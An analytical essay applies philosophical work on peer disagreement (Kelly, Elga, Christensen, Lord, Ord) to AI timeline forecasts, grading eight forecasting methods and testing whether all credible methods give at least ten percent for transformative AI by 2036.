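Thomas Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), argues that disagreement with an equal need not change your mind. Suppose two equally able people have studied the same evidence, but one believes a claim and the other denies it. Kelly thinks that if the evidence does support the claim, the person who believes it may reasonably go on believing it, because that person has judged the evidence correctly and the other has not.

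He argues that the number of people on each side of a dispute can depend on accidents. He imagines a tyrant who kills everyone on one side of a philosophical dispute. The survivors all agree, but their arguments are no better than before. A funder could create a milder imbalance in AI forecasting by paying for ten models of one kind and one of another.

Kelly also argues that the original evidence still counts after two people discover that they disagree about it. They then have that evidence plus two opinions, one that it supports the claim and one that it doesn't. If the two opinions cancel out, the original evidence still favours the same side. His later chapter, *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), defends the Total Evidence View, on which the right response to a disagreement depends on all the evidence a person has.

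Two of Kelly's examples show what he thinks is wrong with splitting the difference. In both, the evidence supports a probability of 20 percent. In the first, a person who correctly says 20 percent compromises on 50 with a person who says 80. In the second, two people who say 70 and 90 percent compromise on 80. Kelly doubts that two people who have both misread the evidence can become reasonable merely by averaging their mistakes. Averaging forecasts has the same weakness when every forecaster overlooks the same fact.

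Christensen replies that giving another person's opinion its due is only one part of being reasonable, and that someone who has misread the evidence still needs to correct that mistake. He agrees with Kelly, however, that an onlooker who can see that the evidence supports 20 percent should take both opinions into account and settle somewhere below 50. The person who said 20 percent is in a different position because she can use the other person's opinion to check her own reasoning, but can't use her own opinion that way.

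A reader choosing between published forecasts is an onlooker, so both philosophers would let that reader use direct evidence about AI. Someone who has studied METR's measurements and thinks they make early arrival more likely should raise their estimate, even if other people interpret the measurements differently.

You can raise your own estimate without excluding a method as not credible, and Kelly distinguishes the two. He points out that two equally skilled chess players don't always draw. Likewise, you can think someone has misjudged the evidence this time and still regard them as your equal. A forecaster who follows Kelly may therefore give 25 percent and call a 5 percent forecast mistaken, while accepting that a credible method produced it. Kelly's argument can support a high estimate, but not the universal claim.

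Kelly's view is also a poor rule for deciding which methods count. It favours whoever has weighed the evidence correctly, and each side believes that it has. A sceptic convinced that the evidence supports 1 percent could dismiss biological anchors with the same argument. Kelly admits that it is often hard to tell who is right. He may be correct about what each person should believe, but two people who disagree can't use his view to agree on which methods are credible.

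### Absurd answers

Sometimes an answer is so strange that it is evidence of a mistake. In an example Elga takes from Christensen, you work out that each person owes $28 for a modest dinner, and your friend says $280. You should obviously think your friend made a mistake. This seems to conflict with giving your friend's opinion the same weight as your own, because you are judging your friend by the answer.

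Elga resolves the conflict by asking what you would have said before doing the calculation. You would have said that in an ordinary disagreement each of you was equally likely to be right, but that if your friend's answer struck you as absurd, your friend had probably made the mistake. So you can count the absurdity against your friend without relying on your own arithmetic. But if your friend finds your answer just as absurd, and each of you has been wrong in about half of your past disputes of this kind, the two answers are equally likely to be right.

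*What does determining that a disagreement is not a 'peer disagreement' mean?* (Martin 2020) discusses another version, in which a friend claims that half of an $86 bill is $450. You can tell this is wrong without dividing, because a share can't be larger than the total. AI forecasting has a few errors like this. For instance, Davidson could reject Laplace's rule for its absurd implications about the first years of AI research without having any opinion about 2036. The superforecasters who gave explosive growth a lower chance by 2100 than by 2070 also made a clear mistake, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

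A forecast of 3 or 5 percent for 2036 is not such an error, because there is no total to compare it with. Some people find 5 percent ridiculous and others 40 percent, so the dispute resembles Elga's example in which each friend thinks the other's answer is insane. Such reactions have a mixed record in AI. People who scoffed at early predictions of human-level AI were often right, but superforecasters were wrong to think a gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 so unlikely.

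The argument from absurdity works better against extreme forecasts than against a forecast of 5 percent, which already leaves some room for error. Someone who gives transformative AI a one in a million chance of arriving by 2036, or a 99.9999 percent chance, has almost certainly not allowed for the possibility that their own argument is wrong.

### Disagreements that come in clusters

Another of Elga's examples seems closer to AI forecasting. Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann expects Beth to be wrong about that too, and doesn't have to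 give Beth's view equal weight.

One objection is that Ann should treat the whole cluster as a single disputed question and set all of it aside. Elga replies that Ann would then have no definite opinion of how Beth's judgement compares with her own. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics and film criticism, but her view of whether those talents help with ethics depends partly on the ethical views she has set aside.

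Disagreements about AI timelines also come in clusters. Forecasters differ on whether benchmark scores reveal much about real jobs, whether AI can speed up its own development, how fast firms will adopt it, and which earlier technologies are comparable. Someone who shares most of Eli Lifland's answers will think Ege Erdil is wrong on several of these points, and vice versa.

Christensen doubts that Ann has run out of neutral evidence, since she still knows that Beth is intelligent and honest and has heard the arguments. He thinks the pressure to compromise weakens gradually as a disagreement widens, instead of vanishing at some point.

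The philosopher Robert Simpson, whom Martin quotes, raises a stronger objection. He finds Elga's view "back to front" because Ann would give the most weight to people who already share her outlook and the least to those who might show her it is wrong. This would be especially harmful in AI forecasting, since people who share an outlook tend to share its errors.

Martin thinks that judging who is competent in a field requires some standard for how people come to know things in it. If Ann and Beth disagree about the standard, Ann can't tell whether Beth is as reliable as she is, but that gives her no extra reason to think Beth is less reliable. By this argument, an AI researcher who shares no standards with an economist could decline to revise an estimate in response to the economist's forecast. But the researcher couldn't conclude that the economist's method isn't credible, and a defender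 of the universal claim needs that conclusion.

A long run of disagreements can sometimes show that one person is unreliable without anyone assuming who is right. Christensen imagines that 99 percent of almanacs are 98 percent accurate, while the other 1 percent are nearly always wrong. You have excellent reason to think that yours is a good one. Then you start comparing it with a stranger's almanac, and the two contradict each other on every fact you look up. If each entry is simply true or false, and the errors in the two books are unrelated, the probabilities change like this:

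| Facts on which the almanacs disagree | Chance the stranger's almanac is a bad one | Your confidence in your first entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 98% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 93% |
| 17 | almost 100% | over 99% |

A single disagreement should shake your confidence badly, but a few more should restore it, because two good almanacs rarely disagree and you already had reason to trust yours. This reasoning doesn't assume that your own entries are correct.

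AI forecasters can seldom use this argument, because it requires the facts to be unrelated. An economist who doubts that AI will speed up research will probably also expect slower growth, fewer lost jobs and a later date for AGI. The last three views mostly follow from the first, so disagreeing with the economist about all four is close to a single disagreement. The argument also requires a separate reason to think that your own almanac is good, and belonging to one camp or the other is not such a reason.

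The dispute over timelines therefore falls somewhere between a disagreement about arithmetic and one about abortion. Forecasters lack the long shared record of two friends who often split bills, but they have more in common than Ann and Beth do in their dispute over abortion, because they accept the same rules of probability, the same results once a question resolves, and mostly the same measurements of what AI can do. Christensen tentatively suggests that people may use the steps they agree on to judge the steps they dispute. In this case, the agreed steps are enough to show that a method contradicts itself or has a bad record, but not to settle whether AI will speed up its own development.

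### Later criticism of Independence

Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, argues that Independence is false. In one of Lord's examples, you have recently moved into an apartment where someone called Adams used to live. A post office sorter sees that letters for Adams still go to your address, and reasonably believes that Adams lives there. You know that Adams doesn't, because you live there yourself. You can surely dismiss the sorter's opinion by citing what you have seen inside the apartment. But what you have seen is also the reason for your own belief, so Independence would not let you cite it.

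A defender could reply that you may dismiss the sorter because you have more evidence, and that this fact about the two of you doesn't depend on where Adams lives. Lord finds this bizarre, because if you may mention that you have more evidence, you should be allowed to say what it is.

A forecaster who uses a base rate and ignores AI progress since 2020 is somewhat like the sorter, and a critic may point out that omission. But the example doesn't justify ignoring the base rate. What you have seen at home outweighs the letters so heavily that they no longer matter. Recent AI progress doesn't outweigh the history of other technologies to that degree, and forecasters disagree about how much, if at all, it does.

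Lord also describes a roommate who has all the same evidence as you and still thinks Adams lives there. Lord says you can dismiss the roommate just by pointing to the evidence, without finding out whether the roommate is drunk, but expects defenders of equal weight to object.

Defenders have responded by narrowing the principle. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* distinguishes two uses of the same fact. Suppose the restaurant bill contains three 7s and you know your friend is bad at sums with 7s. You may use the figures on the bill to judge your friend's reliability, even though you also used them to calculate your share. You only have to set aside what the figures directly imply about the share.

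In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin (2025) proposes setting aside only the reasons that a disagreement calls into question. In one example, two colleagues have equally good general knowledge of history, and one of them denies that the Black Death happened. The other has just read an article about it and may cite that article, because its contents go beyond the general knowledge on which they are equals. Justin concedes that it isn't clear where general knowledge ends, and that the principle may still give the wrong answer if both have read the article.

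Christensen's distinction is more useful for AI forecasts. The length of tasks AI can now complete bears on both when transformative AI will arrive and the quality of a model that has no input for it. Both sides can check this omission. But a critic who says recent progress shows that the model's answer is too low is relying on the inference in dispute.

Another of Christensen's examples shows why good intentions don't prevent circular reasoning. Isaac loathes his country's president and is convinced the president is a habitual liar. He realises that his loathing may distort this belief. It may also distort his opinion of how reliable the president's supporters are, so he can't safely use that opinion to check the belief. Someone who has built a career on early AI, or on scepticism about it, faces the same difficulty when deciding which forecasting methods are credible. Christensen has no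 complete solution, but it would help to decide on the criteria before looking at the forecasts each method produces.

### Three tests for an exclusion

These arguments suggest three tests for any proposed exclusion:

- **Hidden output:** someone can apply the criterion without seeing the method's probability for 2036.
- **Equal treatment:** the person who proposes the criterion also applies it to methods that give high probabilities.
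- **Predicted errors:** methods that fail the criterion make more mistakes on other questions that events have already settled.

Most people who judge AI forecasts already know what the most famous ones predict, so it is hard to hide a method's output from them. They can instead imagine a second method with the same fault but the opposite answer. If they would overlook the fault in the second method, they are objecting to the first method's answer rather than its fault.

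A criterion can pass the tests of hidden output and equal treatment and still be worthless. For example, excluding every forecaster whose surname begins with K would remove both Karnofsky and Kokotajlo. This wouldn't be circular, but there is no reason to think these people forecast badly. The test of predicted errors is meant to rule out such criteria, but it is the hardest to run because so few relevant questions have resolved.

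The table applies the tests to four exclusions that people might propose.

| Excluded | Reason | Hidden output | Equal treatment | Predicted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A base-rate method | It ignores AI progress since 2020 | Passes | Would also remove some high forecasts | Weak evidence |
| Superforecasters | They underestimated that progress | Passes | Would also remove other groups | Some evidence, on AI questions |
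| Economists | They do not take advanced AI seriously | Fails unless reworded | Would also remove some high forecasts | No evidence yet |
| Forecasters in a certain community | The community expects short timelines | Fails unless reworded | Fails | No clear evidence |

#### A base-rate method that ignores recent progress

Davidson's model has no input for what AI can do, and a reader can see this without knowing that its forecast is 8 percent. But the same objection applies to some high forecasts. Laplace's rule also ignores AI progress, and it gave 20 percent for 2036 when applied in 2020. Biological anchors also dates from 2020, so its original 18 percent can't reflect anything that has happened since.

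There is a little evidence that ignoring recent data leads to errors. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, extending the current trend seems to have worked better than predicting no change. But the tournament's questions covered many subjects and only a few years.

Because the base-rate method's omissions are known, a forecaster can add the missing evidence instead of excluding the method. Suppose Davidson's figure is now about 6 percent. Progress since 2020 would raise it to 10 percent if that progress were about 1.7 times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. The version that counts only calendar years gives just under 3 percent, so reaching 10 percent would require a ratio of about 4. A ratio of 1.7 seems modest after six years of rapid progress, while a ratio of 4 is easier to dispute. Either way, the forecaster still uses the base rate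 as a starting point, as Karnofsky did in 2021.

#### Superforecasters who underestimated AI

A judge can score superforecasters on resolved questions without looking at what they predict for 2036. This criterion also avoids bootstrapping, because it relies on what happened rather than on anyone's opinion of what will happen.

Applying the exclusion rule equally is harder. A rule that excludes everyone who gave low probabilities to AI results that then occurred would also exclude the tournament's domain experts, since they underestimated AI too. A rule that excludes any source whose AI forecasts were far off in either direction might also exclude *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress on its numerical measures than occurred.

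Despite their errors on AI, superforecasters were no less accurate than the experts overall, but they later made a similar mistake about how soon AI would match human forecasters. Repeated errors in the same direction are a good reason to give their AI forecasts less weight or to adjust them upwards, but they don't show that the forecasts contain no information. Excluding superforecasters for what they said in 2022 would also discard the forecasts they made in 2026, after they had seen where they went wrong.

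#### Economists who do not take advanced AI seriously

Whether this exclusion is circular depends on what "seriously" means. If economists fail to take AI seriously just by giving it a low probability, then the criterion excludes forecasts for being low, and nobody could apply it without seeing their probabilities.

A better criterion would be based on things others can observe, such as whether the economist has read the main arguments and considered what would happen to growth if AI could do research. The three academic economists who reviewed Davidson's report on explosive growth would pass, although two of them still thought such growth very unlikely. Some people who give high probabilities might fail, including AI researchers who answered a survey without much thought.

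Nobody has yet shown that economists who pay little attention to advanced AI do worse on AI questions that have resolved. The study tracking 69 economists alongside AI experts might eventually provide that evidence. Until then, the case for excluding economists rests on their disagreement with AI researchers on a cluster of linked questions, and Simpson's objection to Elga applies to it. Economists rely on a different history from most AI researchers, which is a good reason to include them.

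#### Forecasters in a community that expects short timelines

This exclusion is defined by the disputed conclusion, though sceptics may find it as natural as others find the previous three. Nobody can identify a community that expects short timelines without knowing what its members expect. Once a sceptic has excluded them, most of the people who remain will expect later dates. The sceptic could then say that hardly any independent forecaster gives more than ten percent, but this would mean as little as the universal claim does after someone has removed all the low methods.

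The exclusion also treats forecasters unequally. The same reasoning would exclude superforecasters for belonging to a community that expects long timelines, and few sceptics would accept that.

The criterion would not be circular if it referred to employers, funders and shared sources, because a judge could then apply it without seeing any forecasts. It would count Erdil's time at Epoch AI against him despite his long timelines, and it would keep an unconnected academic who gives 40 percent. But it would only show that members of the community probably make related errors, whether they joined because of the evidence or for other reasons. That could justify counting ten of them as one or two opinions, but not excluding them all.

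Forecasters with short timelines show no clear sign of doing worse on other questions. In Epoch AI's survey of forecasts for 2025, they did not score significantly worse than other respondents.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster who has studied AI progress and finds that it strongly favours early arrival might openly exclude any method that points the other way. The forecaster may be right about the evidence, but it would be a mistake to then cite the agreement among the remaining methods as further support, because they were selected for their conclusions.

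Suppose the forecaster starts by giving transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, or odds of 1 to 9. The forecaster judges that recent progress is three times as likely if the AI will arrive by then as if it won't, which raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. Because of this evidence, the forecaster drops every method that gives less than 10 percent. The remaining methods all give at least 10 percent, and the forecaster treats their agreement as further evidence, twice as likely if the AI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. This raises the odds to 6 to 9, or 40 percent.

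Raising the estimate from 25 to 40 percent is a mistake. After the exclusion, the remaining methods would have agreed whether or not transformative AI was coming by 2036, so their agreement adds no evidence, just as the agreement of Goldman's follower adds none.

Kelly illustrates double counting with car insurance. Teenagers drive more recklessly on average, so an insurer that knows only a driver's age should consider it. But if the insurer knows exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drives, age adds nothing, and using both would count the same risk twice. Similarly, if you have all the evidence behind someone's belief, the fact that they hold it may give you no further reason to share it.

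Kelly doesn't think this argument is decisive, and it seems too strong for AI forecasts. Nobody can be sure they have weighed the evidence correctly, so another person's estimate is still a useful check. But the warning applies to a reader who raises their estimate because of METR's measurements and then treats the AI Futures Model as separate confirmation, since that model builds on the same measurements. Combining the measurements with Davidson's figure avoids this problem because his model doesn't use them.

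Justin finds a related error in a proposal by the philosopher David Enoch. Enoch thinks that when someone you considered your equal disagrees with you, you may become somewhat less confident and also consider that person less reliable. Justin objects that this counts the disagreement twice, because it must be a sign either of your mistake or of the other person's. This objection is too strong, because when you don't know who is mistaken, one disagreement can justify both changes without being counted twice. In Christensen's almanac example, one contradiction lowers your confidence in your own entry to 60 percent and raises the chance that the stranger's almanac is a bad one from 1 to 20 percent. Similarly, a surprisingly low forecast can reasonably lower both your own estimate and your trust in the method.

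A forecaster can use all the evidence without counting any of it twice by keeping the low-probability methods, combining them with the others, and adding recent AI progress wherever a method omits it. The forecaster can also estimate the date directly from the evidence, without appealing to how many methods agree. Either approach could produce a well-supported estimate above ten percent. But if the forecaster uses the evidence to decide which methods to keep, a sceptic who interprets that evidence differently has no reason to be persuaded by the fact that all the remaining methods give at least ten percent.

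## Applying the same criteria to every method

A fair test of the ten percent claim applies the same criteria to every method, whatever it forecasts. Four of the eight methods compared here are explicit models: Davidson's base-rate model, Cotra's biological anchors, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' ten-step estimate, and the AI Futures Model, which the group behind *AI 2027* maintains. The other four are judgment-based forecasts from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the Metaculus community, and Toby Ord.

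### Grades before forecasts

The grades have these meanings:

- **Track record:** good means accurate scored forecasts about AI. Fair means a mixed record, or a good one on other subjects. Poor means no record or a bad one.
- **Independence:** good means no ties to the short-timelines community and no sources in common with the other methods. Fair means mostly separate people or mostly separate sources. Poor means that the forecast comes from inside the community or draws heavily on other timeline forecasts.
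- **Assumptions:** good means that the forecasters stated all of them and that events have borne out most of the disputed ones. Fair means that they stated all of them. Poor means that a reader can't recalculate the answer.
- **Reasoning:** good means reasons for the inputs and replies to critics. Fair means some reasons. Poor means little more than a number.

| Method | Track record | Independence | Assumptions | Reasoning |
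|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate model | Poor: predicts nothing before AGI | Fair: an AI risk funder's report, but with separate data | Fair: main input untestable | Good: explains inputs, answers reviewers |
| Biological anchors | Poor: headline date looks too late | Poor: author, funder and most reviewers close to the community | Good: most disputed inputs held up | Good: long report with outside reviews |
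| Ten-step estimate | Poor: none | Fair: the two authors' own inputs | Fair: later steps untestable | Good: reasons for each step, replies to critics |
| AI Futures Model | Fair: earlier scenario ran somewhat fast | Poor: authors belong to the community | Fair: all adjustable, many are guesses | Good: explains changes, admits errors |
| AI researcher survey | Poor: similar survey far too slow on mathematics | Fair: mostly outside the AI safety movement | Poor: none stated | Poor: combined answers only |
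| Superforecasters | Fair: strong elsewhere, too slow on AI | Fair: outside the community, but from one pool | Poor: no calculation | Fair: organisers analyse their reasons |
| Metaculus | Fair: decent scores on short questions | Poor: overlaps with the community | Poor: none stated | Poor: comments, but no reasons for the combined figure |
| Ord | Poor: no scored forecasts | Poor: draws on other people's forecasts | Poor: no calculation | Fair: explains the breadth, not the median |

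The best recent evidence on track records comes from Benjamin Todd of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, whose *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated that progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

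AI researchers' forecasts were especially poor on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. The comparison suits Todd's own view, since Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But readers can check the results, and Todd reports having given such a solution only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

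The *AI 2027* group now estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It also had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The current model is too new to have much of a record of its own, so a rating of "fair" seems right.

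The model's assumptions are harder to grade. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) acknowledges that some inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. By August 2026 the group had three ways to estimate when AI will automate coding: the length of tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and the group concedes that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

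The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also lists, as a reason for shifting its timelines earlier, that some AI company researchers the group respects still expected automated AI research soon. The group didn't rely on this much, but it is one more reason for a poor grade on independence.

### What the eight methods forecast

The next table uses each method's latest published forecast. "Bound" marks a figure for another year that limits the possible figure for 2036.

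| Method | By end of 2036 | How obtained | Forecast made | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate model | 8% | Published | 2021 | AGI |
| Biological anchors | 18% | Published | 2020 | Transformative AI |
| Ten-step estimate | Under 0.4% | Bound, from 2043 | 2023 | AI can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less |
| AI Futures Model's authors | At least 35–65% | Bound, from 2027 | November 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, if nobody deliberately slows progress |
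| AI researcher survey | 28%, or just under 10% | Interpolated | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task, or can automate every occupation |
| Superforecasters | 11–22% | Interpolated | Spring 2026 | Most panel members agree that AGI exists |
| Metaculus | 50–75% | Bound and quartile | 2026 | One system passes tests of conversation, knowledge, programming and robotics |
| Ord | About 45% | Interpolated | March 2026 | AI could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and doubles the pace of science and technology |

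The AI Futures figure comes from a sudden revision. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Previously, even the team member with the earliest forecast had given such an AI only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027, so the chance by 2036 must be at least that high.

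This forecast relies partly on judgment. In August, with Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70 percent chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60 and 80 percent. The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Even if a slowdown would rule out such AI until after 2036, it would have to be more than 71 percent likely to bring the lower figure from 35 percent to below 10 percent.

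The figures for the AI researchers are estimated from three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent gave. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski 2024) explains that analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps require judgment calls, as does interpolating a figure for 2036. The choice between 28 percent and just under 10 percent matters more. Convergence Analysis gives little weight to the lower answer because it suspects that some respondents took "full automation of labour" to mean that firms had adopted the machines. That is plausible, though the survey asked people to think about feasibility.

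There is no published figure for the superforecasters' probability of AGI by the end of 2036. The Forecasting Research Institute reports an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a median date of 2047, which together imply a 40 percent chance by 2047. If the yearly chance is constant from now on, the probability by the end of 2036 is about 22 percent. If the yearly chance starts near zero and rises steadily, the probability is about 11 percent, and a steeper rise would put it below the floor.

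On Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters give a median of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The range probably covers the middle half of the combined forecast, which would put 75 percent of the probability before late 2036. Even if it doesn't, the median implies at least 50 percent by then. The median has changed little since February 2024, when Convergence Analysis recorded it as 2031. The community seems to have expected much of the progress that later led other forecasters to change their dates.

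The system in the Metaculus question might not transform the economy quickly. A much smaller group, of 35 forecasters, predicts median world economic growth of 7.4 percent five years after AGI, about half the 15 percent a year that some definitions of transformative AI require. The site's forecasts also conflict with each other. Adding the median wait for superintelligence, 28 months, to the median date for "weakly general" AI, September 2027, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the first general AI system. Adding medians from different groups is crude, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on the 75 percent.

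Some of the older figures would change with updated inputs. Cotra's own estimate had risen to 35 percent by 2022. Davidson later built a brain-based model that originally forecast AGI in 2040, and the AI Futures Project reports that newer data on computing power and algorithms moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson's base-rate figure has probably fallen to about 6 percent.

### The floor under each rule

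Suppose a method needs at least a fair grade to pass a criterion. The averages below give each admitted method equal weight, except in the last row, where each good grade adds two points of weight and each fair grade adds one. The lower and higher averages use the low and high ends of each range, respectively, and both use 0.4 percent for the ten-step estimate.

| Rule | Methods admitted | Does every method give at least 10%? | Average |
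|---|---|---|---|
| No test | All eight | No | 22–33% |
| Track record alone | AI Futures, superforecasters, Metaculus | Yes | 32–54% |
| Independence alone | Base-rate, ten-step, AI researchers, superforecasters | No | 7–15% |
| Assumptions alone | Base-rate, biological anchors, ten-step, AI Futures | No | 15–23% |
| Reasoning alone | Base-rate, biological anchors, ten-step, AI Futures, superforecasters, Ord | No | 20–26% |
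| All four criteria | None | No method left to test | None |
| Any three criteria | Base-rate, ten-step, AI Futures, superforecasters | No | 14–24% |
| Grades set weights | All eight | No | 17–26% |

The universal claim is true only when track record is the sole criterion. Even this result is fragile, because it depends on the superforecasters' interpolated figure of 11 percent. Using their 2022 forecasts, which were about 7 percent, would have made the claim false. Raising the pass mark from fair to good would also make the claim true under the assumptions criterion, but only because biological anchors would be the one method that still passed.

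The claim about the average holds up much better, because only the independence rule can put the average below ten percent. Whether it does depends mainly on which survey question is used. With the low end of the superforecasters' range, the average is 7 percent using the answer about occupations and 12 percent using the answer about tasks.

If a method must pass all four criteria, one disputable grade can decide the result. Someone might raise the track record of Davidson's model from poor to fair because AGI has not yet arrived, as the model led people to expect. The model would then be the only method to pass, and both versions of the claim would be false at 8 percent. If someone instead raised the AI Futures Model's grade for independence, because its authors publish forecasts that go against their earlier ones, it would be the only method to pass, and both versions would be true. Neither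 change is outrageous, although the first is generous because nearly everyone expected these years to pass without AGI.

When the grades only set weights, no single grade matters this much. Each of the four models gets four points, superforecasters get three, and the rest get one each. Removing the AI Futures Model's weight lowers the bottom of the range from 17 to 13 percent. Removing Metaculus and Ord as well leaves a range of 9 to 12 percent, so the claim about the average becomes doubtful only if a critic rejects all three of the highest forecasts.

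The type of average also matters. With the same weights, the geometric mean of odds gives between just under 10 and 14 percent, mostly because of the ten-step estimate. Without that estimate, the lower figure rises to 18 percent. A forecaster who prefers the geometric mean therefore has to decide whether an estimate for AI that does nearly all human work, including physical work, belongs in an average about transformative AI, which may not need cheap robots.

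The list of methods is a choice, and a critic could add others that give low estimates. With equal weights and the low figures, the average would stay at or above ten percent even if nine more methods were added that each gave zero.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

When methods disagree, one response is to average their forecasts. In his Forethought essay, Ord argues for a related response, which is to spread the probability over a wide range of dates because experts have disagreed for so long. His own median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

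Ord gives two reasons against a narrow forecast. First, many intelligent and informed people disagree about the date, and anyone who gives a narrow forecast assumes there is almost no chance that the others judge better, though between equals that happens about half the time. Some of them also work in other fields and rely on evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can judge well. Second, many of the experts are unsure themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, had a distribution that peaked in 2028 but put only 27 percent of the probability by then. His 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided that distribution by American presidential terms, with 28 percent in the current term, 35 percent in the next and 13 percent in the one after, for a total of 76 percent by January 2037.

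The shape of Ord's distribution makes the floor easy to reach. His tenth percentile is 3 years away and his median about 12. A sceptic who kept this shape but multiplied every waiting time by the same factor would still give at least ten percent by the end of 2036 with any median up to about 2069. Erdil's median of 2045 and the expert panel's, which is around 2057 once the chance of no AGI this century is included, are both well before 2069.

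One objection is that Ord has to choose whose disagreement counts. His example of a late forecaster is Erdil, whose date is only seven years after his own. He looks beyond the AI safety community by citing Metaculus and the survey of thousands of AI researchers, but he doesn't discuss anyone who gives AGI less than a 1 percent chance by 2043. If "informed" means having studied the arguments that persuade Ord, it excludes people who dismissed those arguments early on, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about how soon AGI will arrive.

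Ord's point about other fields suggests including a wider group of forecasters, which would lower the average less than one might expect. If one group gives 30 percent for 2036 and another gives 1 percent, the average falls below 10 percent only if the second group gets more than about 69 percent of the weight. The universal claim is more vulnerable, because a single credible method that gives a low probability is enough to refute it. Ord argues that people should take their opponents seriously, and anyone who takes a 1 percent forecaster seriously has accepted such a method.

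A broad distribution also restrains people who expect AI very soon. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a risk of AI takeover within a year. METR's report had prompted many of these changes. If its estimate is wrong, everyone who relied on it will have moved too far, so their new agreement is a poor reason to abandon a broad distribution.

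### Climate models that warm too fast

Climate scientists also have many models that disagree, and some of them weight the models by performance and independence. Reto Knutti and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2017. The weight of model *i* is proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²))

Dᵢ is the distance between the model's results and climate observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between its results and those of another model *j*. The sum runs over all the other models, and the two σ terms set how quickly weight falls with error and with similarity. If two models are identical and unlike all the rest, Sᵢⱼ is zero for that pair and the denominator is 2. Each then gets half the weight it would have had alone, so copying a model gives it no extra influence.

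In the newest climate models available for the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. The IPCC judged that the true value was very likely between 2 and 5 °C, based on observed warming, the physics of clouds and other processes, and evidence about ancient climates. It then used this evidence to adjust its projections of global temperature instead of simply averaging the models.

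Some climate scientists, including Zeke Hausfather, want researchers to screen out or adjust the models that warm too fast, because a plain average that includes them exaggerates future warming. Others want to keep them, since a model can get global warming wrong and still simulate regional rainfall well, and these models help people study unlikely but severe outcomes.

Discounting a climate model for warming too fast isn't circular in the way that rejecting a forecast for being too high would be, because thermometers and ice cores record the climate independently of any model. The same evidence also counts against models that warm too slowly. The models aren't fully independent of this evidence, because some modelling groups adjust them to match past warming, but evidence from ancient climates provides a further check.

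AI forecasters also have some separate observations. According to Todd's comparison, AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026 and 97 percent for 2030, and most of the others expected even less. Results like this are a good reason to give less weight to any method that predicted slow progress on benchmarks, and the same standard would apply to a method that predicted progress far faster than what occurred.

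Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on output or employment by now, and so far it has had none. A sceptic who doubts that high benchmark scores will soon transform the economy has lost little credibility, because the benchmarks don't measure economic effects.

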